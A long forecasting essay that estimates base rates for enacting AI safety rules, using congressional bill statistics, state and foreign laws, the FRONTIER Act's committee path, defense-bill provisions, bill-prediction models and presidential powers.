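A bill can die while its contents become law inside another bill. Kang (2015), in *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector*, measured how often this happened to all the energy policies that members of Congress proposed in 2007 and 2008, excluding those in spending bills. She used a computer to match bill sections with similar wording, then grouped the sections that dealt with the same issue and affected the industry in the same direction. She counted each group as one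 policy, and the average policy appeared in three bills.

Only 5 of the 445 bills containing these policies (1.1%) became law, but 45 of the 538 policies (8.4%) did, because the few bills that passed contained many policies each. Kang gives the example of a solar energy tax credit that Congress put into the 2008 bank bailout after the energy bill containing it failed. Anyone who had followed only the energy bill would have wrongly recorded that the credit was not enacted.

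The 8.4% covers a two-year Congress. Assuming a constant hazard, the annual probability is 1 − (1 − 0.084)^(1/2), or 4.3%. That is about five times the rate for a single bill in the 118th Congress.

The Congress Kang studied enacted 4.1% of all its bills and joint resolutions, compared with 1.7% in 2023–24. Scaling her figure down in proportion would cut a policy's chance of enactment to about 1.7% a year, but that correction is probably too large because Congress now puts more into each law. According to Brookings (2024), the Congress of 1947–48 enacted 906 public laws averaging 2.5 pages, and the one of 1973–74 enacted 649 averaging 5.3 pages. The National Archives lists 138 laws for the current Congress, averaging about 23 pages. They total 3,111 pages, not far below the 3,443 pages of 1973–74, with only about a fifth as many laws. Three laws, two of them spending acts and the third on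 housing, account for 79% of the pages enacted in 2026.

The National AI Initiative Act, which set up federal coordination of AI research, became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defense authorization. Its passage is evidence that AI legislation can be enacted through that bill, but it doesn't help estimate the chance of a safety mandate because the Act placed no safety duty on developers.

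Kang's sample differs from AI safety in two other ways. It includes tax credits and loan guarantees, which companies want, as well as regulations, which they often resist. Energy proposals could also be added to a large bill, the major energy act that Congress passed in December 2007. AI safety has no comparable bill, so its supporters would have to persuade the managers of a defense or spending bill to include it. Both differences suggest a rate below 4.3% for a strict safety duty, unless party leaders make AI a priority.

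The 4.3% is also the chance that one particular policy passes, whereas most forecasting questions resolve yes if any of several does. If five such duties (incident reporting, outside audits, mandatory testing, a shutdown capability and security standards for model files) each passed or failed independently, the chance of at least one passing would be about 20% a year. But members have been negotiating over them as one package, so the true figure is closer to 4.3%.

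### Counting issues

Government can also act on a problem without passing any of the proposals first put forward. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) counts outcomes by issue. Between 1999 and 2002, the researchers asked Washington lobbyists which federal issue they had worked on most recently, then followed each of the resulting 98 issues over two Congresses. The most active organizations were most likely to be sampled, so the issues roughly represent what lobbyists spend their time on.

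Policy had not changed on almost 70% of issues after two years, or on 60% after four. If the chance of change was the same every year for issues still unchanged, it was 1 − 0.6^(1/4), or 12%.

Issues became less likely to change over time. About 30% changed in the first two years, or roughly 16% a year. Of those still unchanged, about one in seven changed in the next two years, or roughly 7% a year. One likely explanation is that lobbyists named some issues because a decision was close. Once those were settled, a larger share of the remaining issues were old stalemates. Congress has considered federal AI safety law since 2023 without acting, which points to the lower rate, but the incidents and negotiations of 2026 make the issue more active than most stalemates.

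The study counted both new statutes and agency regulations as changes, including those that only partly satisfied their supporters. The researchers called a change significant if it was likely to greatly affect the people concerned and its advocates got most of what they wanted. Over four years, significant changes were more than twice as common as modest ones, so they made up at least two thirds of the 40%. That puts the yearly chance of a significant change at about 7.5% or a little more. Some of these changes, such as the repeal of the estate tax, removed burdens instead of adding them.

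Two of the 98 issues ended in binding safety rules. Congress ordered the federal workplace safety agency to write regulations to reduce needle injuries in hospitals, and no member voted against it. The Environmental Protection Agency limited sulfur in gasoline after a report showed that this would cut pollution more than redesigning engines would. Car manufacturers and environmental groups supported the limit, and mainly oil refineries opposed it. Both rules had narrow technical aims and broad support. AI safety bills are harder to pass because companies, states and both parties still disagree about what a federal standard should displace.

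Some evidence supports applying the general rate to regulation anyway. Baumgartner and colleagues found that policy change was equally likely whether or not a proposal would alter the government's regulatory authority. But they studied only 98 issues, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference. A forecaster might use 12% for the chance that federal policy on AI risk changes at all in a year, and a lower figure for the chance that Congress itself imposes a new duty.

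### Counting years

The most direct approach is to count the years in which Congress enacted a safety duty for AI developers. There are none so far, but an estimate of 0% would be too low, since every first law follows years without one. Laplace's rule of succession is the traditional way to avoid an estimate of zero. If an event happened in s out of n years, the rule estimates its chance in the next year as (s + 1)/(n + 2).

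The rule assumes that, before any data are seen, every yearly chance p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After n years without the event, the plausibility of each p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging p with those weights gives 1/(n + 2), which is equivalent to adding one imaginary Yes and one imaginary No to the record.

The estimate then depends on the year in which the record starts. 2026 counts as a year without a rule here, although a few weeks of it remain. Starting in 2017, as Khan and colleagues do, gives ten years without a rule and an estimate of 1/12, or 8.3%. Starting in 2023, the first full year after the release of ChatGPT, gives four such years and an estimate of 1/6, or 16.7%. Starting in 1956, when researchers began to use the name "artificial intelligence", gives 1/73, or 1.4%. There is a good case for 2023, because the number of federal AI bills doubled that year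 and few legislators had thought about frontier models before then.

The estimate also depends on the choice of time unit, which is a reason for caution about the method. Since the start of 2023, two Congresses have passed without a safety law. Laplace's rule gives the next one a 1/4 chance of enacting one, or 13.4% a year. Counting the same period as 48 months gives 1/50 a month, or about 21.5% a year. With so short a record, the estimate comes entirely from the imaginary Yes that the rule adds, which raises the yearly figure more when the unit is a month than when it is a Congress.

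A better approach starts from a rate m found in another reference class and treats it as worth w years of evidence. If s of the n years observed produced a law, the estimate is (mw + s)/(w + n). Laplace's rule, which assumes that all chances are equally plausible, is the special case with m = 0.5 and w = 2. Before any evidence, it puts the chance of a law at 50% a year, which nobody familiar with Congress would accept. If w is 10, the four years since 2023 without a law lower Kang's 4.3% to 0.43/14, or 3.1%, and the 12% from Baumgartner and colleagues to 1.2/14, or 8.6%. The choice of w is a judgment. With w at 5 the results would be 2.4% and 6.7%, and with w at 20 they would be 3.6% and 10%.

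That range of about 3% to 9% is the most defensible starting point for a federal statute. It reflects the failure to legislate since 2023 without relying on those four years alone, and it doesn't depend on whether any particular bill passes.

The count changes a lot if presidential and agency actions qualify. In October 2023 President Biden used an existing law, the Defense Production Act, to make developers of the most powerful models report safety-test results to the government. If that order counts, one of the four years was a Yes, and Laplace's rule gives 2/6, or 33%. If the export directive to Anthropic also counts, the rule gives 3/6, or 50%. These numbers are crude, but most binding federal AI rules have come from outside Congress, and a forecaster who looks only at bills will miss them.

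### American states

States pass AI bills much more often than Congress does. *Local US officials' views* reports that 14 of 191 state AI bills became law in 2023, or 7.3%. In the trade association count for 2025 mentioned earlier, 131 of 1,134 became law, or 11.6%. The two counts may use different definitions of an AI bill, so the rise in the percentage is uncertain, but the increase from 14 laws to 131 is too large for definitions alone to explain.

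Few of these laws concern catastrophic risk. California's SB 1047 was the first frontier safety bill to reach a governor. It would have required developers of the largest models to put safeguards in place before training and to keep the ability to shut a model down. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

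Wiener tried again with SB 53, which he introduced in January 2025 and Newsom signed on 29 September. The original bill dealt with whistleblowers and public computing. Wiener added the duties to publish safety frameworks and report incidents only in July, so those provisions went from first text to signature in under three months. A forecaster who judged the bill by its January text would have missed a major frontier safety law.

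New York's RAISE Act took about as long. Legislators introduced it in March 2025 and passed it in June, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December, after negotiating changes. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315.

Three of these four bills became law, but that 75% rate overstates a new frontier safety bill's chance of passing, because all four had already passed a legislature and the list omits bills that died in committee. It is fairer to count each year in which a state could have adopted its first frontier safety law. From 2024 to 2026 there were 148 such chances, excluding 2026 for California and New York, which had already acted. Three states adopted such a law, a rate of 2% per state per year. The chance varies widely between states, since California and New York have big technology industries and full-time legislatures, while some other states' legislatures barely meet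 in a given year.

States have acted much more often. At least one state enacted a frontier safety law in two of the three years, so Laplace's rule gives a 60% chance that at least one will do so in the next year. Industry pressure and the threat of federal preemption could lower that figure.

The California and New York laws mainly make companies disclose how they manage risk, while the vetoed SB 1047 would have regulated what they do. These are too few bills to estimate a rate from, but they suggest that a forecasting question that a reporting duty would satisfy deserves a higher probability than one that requires limits on training or release. The speed of these states is a poor guide to federal speed, because in each of them one party controlled both the legislature and the governor's office, and none of their legislatures has the U.S. Senate's 60-vote threshold.

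### Other governments

The European Union has the broadest binding law, the AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than three years later. Someone who asked each April from 2021 whether the act would become law within twelve months would have seen three No answers and then a Yes. The act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year after it entered into force. The EU has since postponed many of the duties on high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. A question about enactment can therefore resolve years before a question about when companies must comply.

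China moved much faster because its internet regulator could issue rules without a new statute. The regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. The rules require providers of public-facing services to pass security assessments, and they largely concern controlling content. *Local US officials' views* notes that China also put a general "Artificial Intelligence Law" on its legislative agenda in 2023.

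South Korea's legislature passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the law took effect in January 2026. It includes safety duties for very large models, but the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. Japan passed an AI law in May 2025 under which the government asks companies to cooperate but has no penalties to impose. That law would not meet the definition of a binding AI-risk rule.

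Two other governments announced AI rules but didn't enact them. Canada's government introduced its AI and Data Act in June 2022, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* reports that it failed in a House of Commons committee. In July 2024 the British government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models. The same paper said a draft might appear within a few months of February 2025, but there is still no bill in December 2026. Britain's governing party had a large majority in the House of Commons, so the delay can't be due to a lack of votes. A leader's promise to legislate is evidence that a law is coming, but not that it will pass within twelve months.

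These six cases give a rough adoption rate of 21% a year from 2023 to 2025. The EU, China and South Korea adopted rules in that period, which makes three adoptions in 14 government-years, counting each government only until it adopted a rule. Starting the count in 2021, when the EU proposed its law, adds 12 government-years without an adoption and lowers the rate to 12%. If only the EU's law counts, on the grounds that China's rules are mostly about content and South Korea's fine is too small to matter, the rate from 2023 is one adoption in 17 government-years, or 6%.

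Even the lower figures are probably too high for the United States. The six governments are on the list because they proposed or adopted something notable, and most countries did neither. In Canada, Britain and Japan, the cabinet normally controls what the legislature votes on, and China's regulator needed no legislative vote. No foreign government on the list needs both a three-fifths majority and the approval of a separately elected president.

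### Choosing a reference class

The table converts each count into a yearly chance, assuming a constant hazard over two years for bills and policies and over four years for issues. The last column gives the question for which each rate is the most natural starting point.

| Reference class | Record | Yearly chance | Suitable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bill in Congress, 2023–24 | 274 of 16,554 in two years | 0.8% | Will this particular bill become law? |
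| Federal AI bills, 2017–August 2025, from Khan and colleagues | 3 of 150 passed, none on safety | About 1% per bill | Will this particular AI bill, of any kind, become law? |
| Federal energy policies, 2007–08, from Kang | 45 of 538 in two years | 4.3% | Will this duty become law in any bill? |
| Lobbied issues, from Baumgartner and colleagues | About 40% changed in four years | 12% | Will federal policy on AI risk change, by statute or regulation? |
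| The same issues, significant change only | At least 27% in four years | At least 7.5% | Will there be a major change, in either direction? |
| Years without a federal AI safety statute, Laplace's rule | 0 of 10 since 2017; 0 of 4 since 2023 | 8.3%; 16.7% | A check on the other rates |
| Policy and issue rates, adjusted for four empty years | As above, with w = 10 | 3.1% to 8.6% | Will Congress enact any new safety duty for AI developers? |
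| State AI bills | 14 of 191 in 2023; 131 of 1,134 in 2025 | 7.3%; 11.6% | Will this state AI bill become law? |
| First frontier safety law in a given state, 2024–26 | 3 in 148 state-years | 2% | Will this state adopt one? |
| At least one state adopting such a law, Laplace's rule | 2 of 3 years | 60% | Will any state adopt one? |
| Six other governments, 2023–25 | 3 in 14 government-years; 1 in 17 counting only the EU | 21%; 6% | Will a government that is already considering rules adopt them? |

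The rate for a single bill suits questions that name a specific bill, such as the AI Kill Switch Act. It is too low for the Metaculus, RAND and Polymarket questions, which any qualifying text can satisfy, including a few paragraphs in a defense bill. The adjusted range of 3.1% to 8.6% is a better starting point for those. Estimates for the RAND and Polymarket questions should be above that range because a law on children's chatbots would also count. For the Metaculus question, the chance of an executive order has to be added separately, since none of the congressional rates includes it.

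The forecast should also reflect the dates it covers. Congress enacts less in a first session than in a second, so a window covering most of 2027 calls for an estimate in the lower half of the range unless something has made AI legislation unusually urgent. A window covering the second half of 2028, including the session after that year's election, calls for a higher estimate even if nothing else has changed.

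## Following a bill through Congress stage by stage

A flat base rate is the same for a bill filed yesterday and for one waiting for the president's signature. A forecaster can do better by splitting the process into stages and estimating the chance that the bill clears each one, given that it has cleared the stages before. The chance that it becomes law is the product:

P(law) = P(committee) × P(first chamber | committee) × P(second chamber | first) × P(agreed text | second) × P(signature | agreed text)

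The vertical bar means "given". When a bill clears a stage, that stage's factor becomes 1 and the forecaster re-estimates the remaining factors, because how the bill cleared also affects its chances. A committee vote of 50 to 2 makes passage on the floor more likely than a vote of 27 to 25 does.

### Typical rates

Published counts cover different stages in different years, so an estimate for a bill's whole path through Congress has to combine several sources. *Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) covers 68,863 bills introduced in Congress between 2001 and 2015. The text of 87% of them never changed because they went no further than introduction. The other 13% roughly approximates the share that got through committee. Of the 150 AI bills that Khan and colleagues collected, 115 stalled in committee or saw no action, so at most 23% got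 through committee.

For the later stages, the Erdős Institute's *118th Congress Project* (2024) counted 15,366 bills introduced by 1 June 2024. The House had passed 539, the Senate 189 and both chambers 81, and 64 had become law. If the House and Senate totals both include those 81, then 647 bills had passed at least one chamber. That is 4.2% of those introduced, about a third of the 13% that make progress. Only one in eight of the 647 had also passed the second chamber, so passage by the House alone doesn't mean a bill is likely to become law.

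Multiplying these rates gives 0.4%, a quarter of the 1.7% that the 118th Congress eventually reached. The count stopped seven months before that Congress ended, and about three quarters of its laws came after that. The rate for the second chamber is therefore too low for a full Congress.

### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Its strictest rules covered companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), these companies would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The draft defined these as foreseeable risks of killing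 or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful autonomous action by a model. Licensed auditors would check compliance every six months, and fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that companies would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

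Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees if introduced as one bill. If each committee had a 70% chance of approving its part, independently of the others, the chance of all eight approving would be about 6%. The sponsors divided the draft, and eleven bills with most of its contents cleared the House Science Committee in July. None had reached the House floor by mid-September.

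The safety provisions went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. It is before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would require companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations to disclose details of these models, plan how to control the worst risks, notify officials of safety incidents and let independent organizations review their work. Splitting the package let the easier parts move, but it separated the safety duties from research and training programs that might have won them votes. The fact that 11 AI bills had cleared committee was therefore only weak evidence that a safety law was coming.

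In September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a recombined package in December. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that would leave in place state laws more protective than the federal one. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. By the end of November Trahan had not released the full text, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

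### The chain at two dates

The table uses the formula to estimate the FRONTIER Act's chance of passing before this Congress ends on 3 January, both on the day it was introduced and on 4 December. The figures for the two dates are judgments that start from the typical rates. The fourth column gives the chance, as seen in July, that the bill becomes law once it has cleared each stage.

| Stage | Typical rate | 23 July | Chance of law once cleared | 4 December |
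|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committee approves the bill | 13% | 30% | 6.4% | 2% |
| House passes it | 32% | 50% | 12.8% | 50% |
| Senate passes it | 13% | 20% | 64% | 20% |
| Chambers agree on one text | 79%, including signature | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| President signs | – | 80% | 100% | 60% |
| Product | 0.4% | 1.9% | – | 0.1% |

In July the bill had better prospects than a typical one because Obernolte chaired the House Republican Policy Committee, his co-author was a Democrat, and the rest of their package was advancing. These advantages justify estimating its chance of clearing committee at more than twice the usual rate. The estimate for Senate passage stays low because the bill would need 60 votes there within five months. The White House had asked Congress in March for a national AI standard, so the president was likely to sign the bill if it reached him.

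Committee approval would have more than tripled the estimate, from 1.9% to 6.4%. House passage would have doubled that. Senate passage would then have raised it fivefold, to 64%, because getting 60 senators to agree was the hardest remaining step.

By December the estimated chance of committee approval had fallen from 30% to 2%, because the text was incomplete, the Republican author had not agreed to it, and 30 days remained. The chance that the president would sign the bill also fell, because the revised version would preserve the stricter state laws that the White House wanted to override.

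The House and Senate estimates, however, don't fall when time is short. They apply only if the committee has already approved the bill, and a committee is very unlikely to do that in the last weeks of a Congress unless leaders have a deal to pass it. Lowering the Senate figure to 5% because few days are left would count the shortage of time twice and make the forecast a quarter of what it should be.

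### Why preemption is the main bargaining point

The safety duties are less divisive than the bill's effect on state law. At the conference Saxena covered, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both large AI developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits. The president of the AFL-CIO, a federation of labor unions, said she would applaud serious AI regulation but rejected "any attempt to tie the hands of states", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the June draft (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

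California and New York already regulate frontier developers, so companies have a reason to want any federal duty to preempt state law. Without preemption, it would add another set of rules instead of replacing several. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast points out that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

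Companies may also be able to get preemption only from Congress. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that the president has no authority to cancel state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). If he is right, the industry has to bargain with Congress, and members who want safety duties can ask for them in return for preemption. Preemption alone has few votes. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

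The sponsors have tried several compromises. The June draft would have ended both the preemption and the audit duties after three years unless Congress renewed them. The July bill barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It left states free to protect minors and to set rules for companies and people who use AI. Trahan's November version would preempt much less, since states could still go beyond the federal rules even in those three areas.

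A concession on preemption raises a bill's chances at some stages and lowers them at others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bill with a federal ceiling has left committee and has a 30% chance of passing a Democratic House, then a 50% chance in the Senate, then a 90% chance of being signed. Its chance of becoming law is the product, 13.5%. Turning the ceiling into a floor might raise the House figure to 80% but lower the other two to 25% and 60%. The chance of a law would then fall slightly, to 12%, even though the bill would be much more likely to pass the House.

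### Provisions that travel in the defense bill

When a bill stalls, its supporters can try to put its contents into a must-pass bill. The chain is then shorter:

P(provision becomes law) = P(in the final text) × P(both chambers pass the bill) × P(signature)

For the annual defense authorization, the last two factors are close to 1. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the bill has passed every year for the last half century. The most important stage is the private negotiation in which House and Senate leaders settle the final text.

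The fiscal 2026 bill shows how uncertain that negotiation is. The version Trump signed into law on 18 December 2025 included new limits on American investment in sensitive foreign technology, according to Mayer Brown's *2026 NDAA Updates To Outbound Investment Rule* (2026). But negotiators left out the Gain AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for advanced chips, after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. An attempt to add preemption of state AI laws also failed, although Trump had publicly called for it and the House majority leader was considering it, according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025).

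On 14 July, a Senate motion to begin debate on the fiscal 2027 defense policy bill got 50 votes to 46, ten short of the 60 it needed. The House passed its version on 22 July. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* gives the vote as 219 to 206, while Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* gives it as 216 to 212. Leaders went on to negotiate a final version despite the failed Senate vote.

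That version is now expected to contain three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China. Eastland gives the minimum period as 18 months, while Lau and colleagues described an updated text with a permanent ban.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips sent abroad.
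- The Match Act would have officials negotiate with allies over chipmaking equipment and then impose controls that also reach foreign companies. Negotiators softened it, so that suppliers could still service restricted machines in China with US permission.

Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the final approval on 3 December, and leaders expected to release the package within days. Both chambers must still pass it, and Trump must sign it. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports support from leaders of both parties and says Republicans have a reason to settle the terms before Democrats take over both chambers in January.

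Scott's approval is a good example of an event that changes the forecast. On the morning of the hearing, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) reported that Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65%. If the defense bill has a 95% chance of passing and a 97% chance of being signed, his estimate implies about a 70% chance that the measures would be in the final text. Raising that to 97% after Scott's approval gives an overall chance of 0.97 × 0.95 × 0.97, or 89%.

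The House version of the defense bill also had an AI incident-reporting program, but it covered the Defense Department's own systems. The House attached a renewal of the Defense Production Act through 2031, which would be more useful to a future president because Biden used that law to make developers report safety tests.

The FRONTIER Act's duties could have taken the same route. In July, a fair guess might have been a 2% chance that they would become law as part of some must-pass bill. If that route and the ordinary one are independent, the total was 1 − 0.981 × 0.98, or 3.9%, about twice the 1.9% for the bill alone. By December, reports on the defense negotiations mentioned chips but no duties for model developers, so even 0.5% is a high estimate for the must-pass route. The total is then about 0.6%, and most of it comes from the must-pass route, which a forecaster tracking only H.R. 9925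 would miss.

### Rival bills

The FRONTIER Act is one of several competing AI proposals. The AI Kill Switch Act is pending in the House, and two Democratic representatives and one Republican released an outline of another AI bill in November. In the Senate, Republican Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would override state laws only where they conflict with it. The draft would also require audits of high-risk AI systems for political discrimination, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*.

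Adding up the chances of such bills overstates the chance that at least one succeeds, because they all depend on whether congressional leaders decide to pass an AI safety law at all. Suppose each of four bills has a 2% chance of getting its main duties into law, whether in its own text or a merged one. Adding gives 8%, and treating the bills as independent gives 7.8%. Now suppose the 2% comes from a 5% chance that leaders decide to pass a law and a 40% chance that each bill's duties are then included. If those inclusions are independent of each other, the chance that at least one bill succeeds is 0.05 × (1 − 0.6⁴), or 4.4%. If leaders would include either all four sets of duties or none, it is 2%.

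Adding the bills' estimates together works only when Congress will pass at most one of the bills and drop the others, and each estimate already allows for that competition. AI bills overlap too much to assume this safely, since a negotiator could copy duties from one bill into another.

The same dependence affects how news about one bill changes the forecast for its rivals. In the example with the 5% chance, if one bill's duties become certain to pass, leaders must have decided to act, so the chance that each other bill's duties will pass rises from 2% to 40%. A rival's progress can therefore raise the forecast for a bill's contents even if it lowers the forecast for the bill itself.

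### The calendar

A bill that makes no progress becomes less likely to pass as the days run out. This Congress had 164 days left on 23 July and has 30 left on 4 December. If the daily chance of enactment stayed constant and there was no news, the 3.9% total probability for the FRONTIER Act's duties would have fallen to 0.7% over that period.

That correction is too severe for a typical bill, because Congress passes so much in its final weeks. If half of the July estimate's hazard fell in the last month, the remaining chance would be 2%. The estimate of 0.6% is lower because, in November, the co-authors disagreed over the revision and the defense negotiators concentrated on chips.

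The last month is less useful, however, to a bill still in committee than to one that is nearly finished. Even with a negotiated text and White House help, the permitting law took 24 days to get from the Senate's vote to advance it to Trump's signature. The FRONTIER Act would have to clear a House committee and then do all of that in about the same time. A forecaster should add up the minimum time each remaining stage needs and, if the total exceeds the days left, give the bill almost no chance of passing by the ordinary route.

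### Statistical models of bill survival

*Textual Predictors of Bill Survival in Congressional Committees* (Yano, Smith and Wilkerson, 2012) modeled one stage of this process, whether a bill survives committee. Adding the bill's text to a model based on facts about its sponsor and committee significantly reduced the model's errors. The Monkey Cage's *Congress's Magic Words* (2012) explains that once the model included the text, information about the sponsor added surprisingly little. Words linked to spending, such as "authorize", raised the predicted chance of committee approval.

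Nay's model covers the whole process. For each Congress from 2001 to 2015, he trained it only on earlier Congresses, as a real forecaster would have to. Its inputs included the sponsor's party and years of service, seniority on the committee, the number of co-sponsors, the subject, the month, and a score for each sentence based on the language of earlier bills that succeeded or failed. A sponsor in the majority party raised a bill's chances considerably. The FRONTIER Act had such a sponsor in 2026, Obernolte, and would have one in 2027 if Trahan were the lead sponsor.

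Only about 4% of the bills became law, so a model that always predicted failure would be right about 96% of the time. Nay used better measures than accuracy, including the Brier score and AUC. AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen successful bill above a randomly chosen failed one (0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect).

| Information used | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Past enactment rate of the chamber | 0.58 | 0.035 |
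| At introduction: text only | 0.76 | 0.035 |
| At introduction: sponsor, committee and timing | 0.83 | 0.031 |
| At introduction: everything | 0.85 | 0.029 |
| Latest version: everything | 0.96 | 0.021 |

Compared with the base rate, the full model cut the Brier score by 17% using bills as introduced and by 40% using their latest versions. Most bills never get a second version, so a bill that has one has already advanced. Part of the 40% improvement therefore comes from information that anyone following the stages by hand would also have.

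The model also can't predict changes to a bill's contents. It gave the bill that became the Affordable Care Act a 23% chance of becoming law at introduction, when the text was a short measure on housing taxes for service members and did not yet include the Senate's health reform.

Nay later helped found PredictGov, which supplied the "prognosis" that the tracking site GovTrack showed for each bill. According to Newswise, PredictGov used hundreds of variables, including amendments and economic trends. Vanderbilt University's *Curious what Congress will do?* (2017) promoted it with a single success, a 15% forecast for a health care bill that House leaders shelved. The base rate was lower than 15%, so it would have been a better forecast for that bill. At the state level, *How Predictable is Your State?* (Eidelman, Kornilova and Argyle, 2018) used over a million bills to predict which would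 get floor action. Combining text with facts about legislators and legislatures improved accuracy by 18% on average over each state's baseline.

Language models bring a new problem, because their training data may include a bill's outcome. *Large Language Models* (2024) had GPT-4o predict whether each chamber would pass 10,000 randomly chosen bills. One version of the prompt told it to use only information available up to the date of introduction, but this instruction doesn't guarantee that it ignored later events. Another version asked it to complete a bill's summary. If a model can fill in the missing text, its training data probably included the bill and may also have included the outcome.

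*GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), the most relevant recent test, measured how well language models could predict which AI policies from around the world would pass. The main model's training data ended in September 2021, and the test policies dated from 2024 or later. Models were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on policies that passed and their accuracy on policies that failed. The main model scored 0.80 when given only a policy's text and 0.89 when also given a dated record of earlier events. A simple rule that used only the policy's jurisdiction scored 0.86, higher than the model with the text alone.

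Le and colleagues also found hardly any confirmed failures among policies recent enough to rule out leakage, because a bill counts as a success on the day it passes but as a failure only when the legislature adjourns, up to two years later. They had only three suitable failures, so they left a fully leak-free test out of their main results. They recorded 68 predictions on pending measures to score after this Congress ends. Their federal data fit the earlier base rates, with 14 of 558 AI-related bills (2.5%) enacted since 2015.

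*Calibrated odds on what Congress actually does*, from the newer site 535.fyi, applies the stage method directly by multiplying the chance that a bill reaches a floor vote, the chance that it passes that vote, and the chance that it survives the other chamber and the president. It uses a separate model for each stage, trained on nine Congresses, and simulates individual members' votes with shared shocks, so many members can change sides together. In tests on past data, its Senate forecasts for bills that reached a vote missed the actual frequencies by 6 to 9 percentage points on average within a single Congress. The site's scoreboard had no resolved live forecasts. Forecasts for bills that never get a vote will resolve when this Congress ends, but nearly all of those bills will have failed, which makes them an easier test than Senate forecasts for bills that do get a vote.

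## Executive orders and other presidential action

A president can act without committee approval, a minority of senators cannot block him, and he does not have to start over when a Congress ends, as a bill does. The forecast therefore depends on what the president wants and what existing law lets him do, and it can go out of date within days. Trump called off the signing of an AI order on 21 May 2026 and signed a revised one on 2 June. On 12 June his Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to take its two most capable models offline. These events took 22 days, two fewer than the permitting law took to go from its first Senate vote to his signature. The president or his successor can undo such acts just as quickly.

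### What a president can require

Three existing statutes matter most when a president wants an order to bind AI companies.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other orders and demand information about industries that matter to national defense. Using it against an AI developer would not necessarily make anyone safer. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke it against Anthropic, which was refusing to remove its guardrails on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models before release* (2026).

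The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president restrict dealings with foreigners after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. Export control law lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States.

None of the three gives the president a general power to decide which models an American company may offer to Americans, but in practice a restriction on foreigners can cut off Americans too. Anthropic had no way to identify and block foreign users in real time, so a license requirement for foreign nationals ended everyone's access to its models.

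Without a statute, a president cannot create a licensing system, set fines or cancel a state law, but he can decide what the government buys. After Anthropic refused Hegseth's demand, Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. Losing government business can cost a company a great deal of money, but a purchasing condition is not a binding rule, because a developer willing to lose that business can ignore the condition.

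### The record since 2023

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 is the only executive order so far to lead to a safety duty for frontier developers. In section 4.2 of *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden used the Defense Production Act to have the Commerce Department collect reports from companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model files from theft, and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do harm. A company could report a bad result and release the model anyway. Trump revoked the order within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025, 448 days after Biden signed it.

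A week before Biden left office, Commerce also issued a rule requiring licenses to export the files of the most powerful closed models. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

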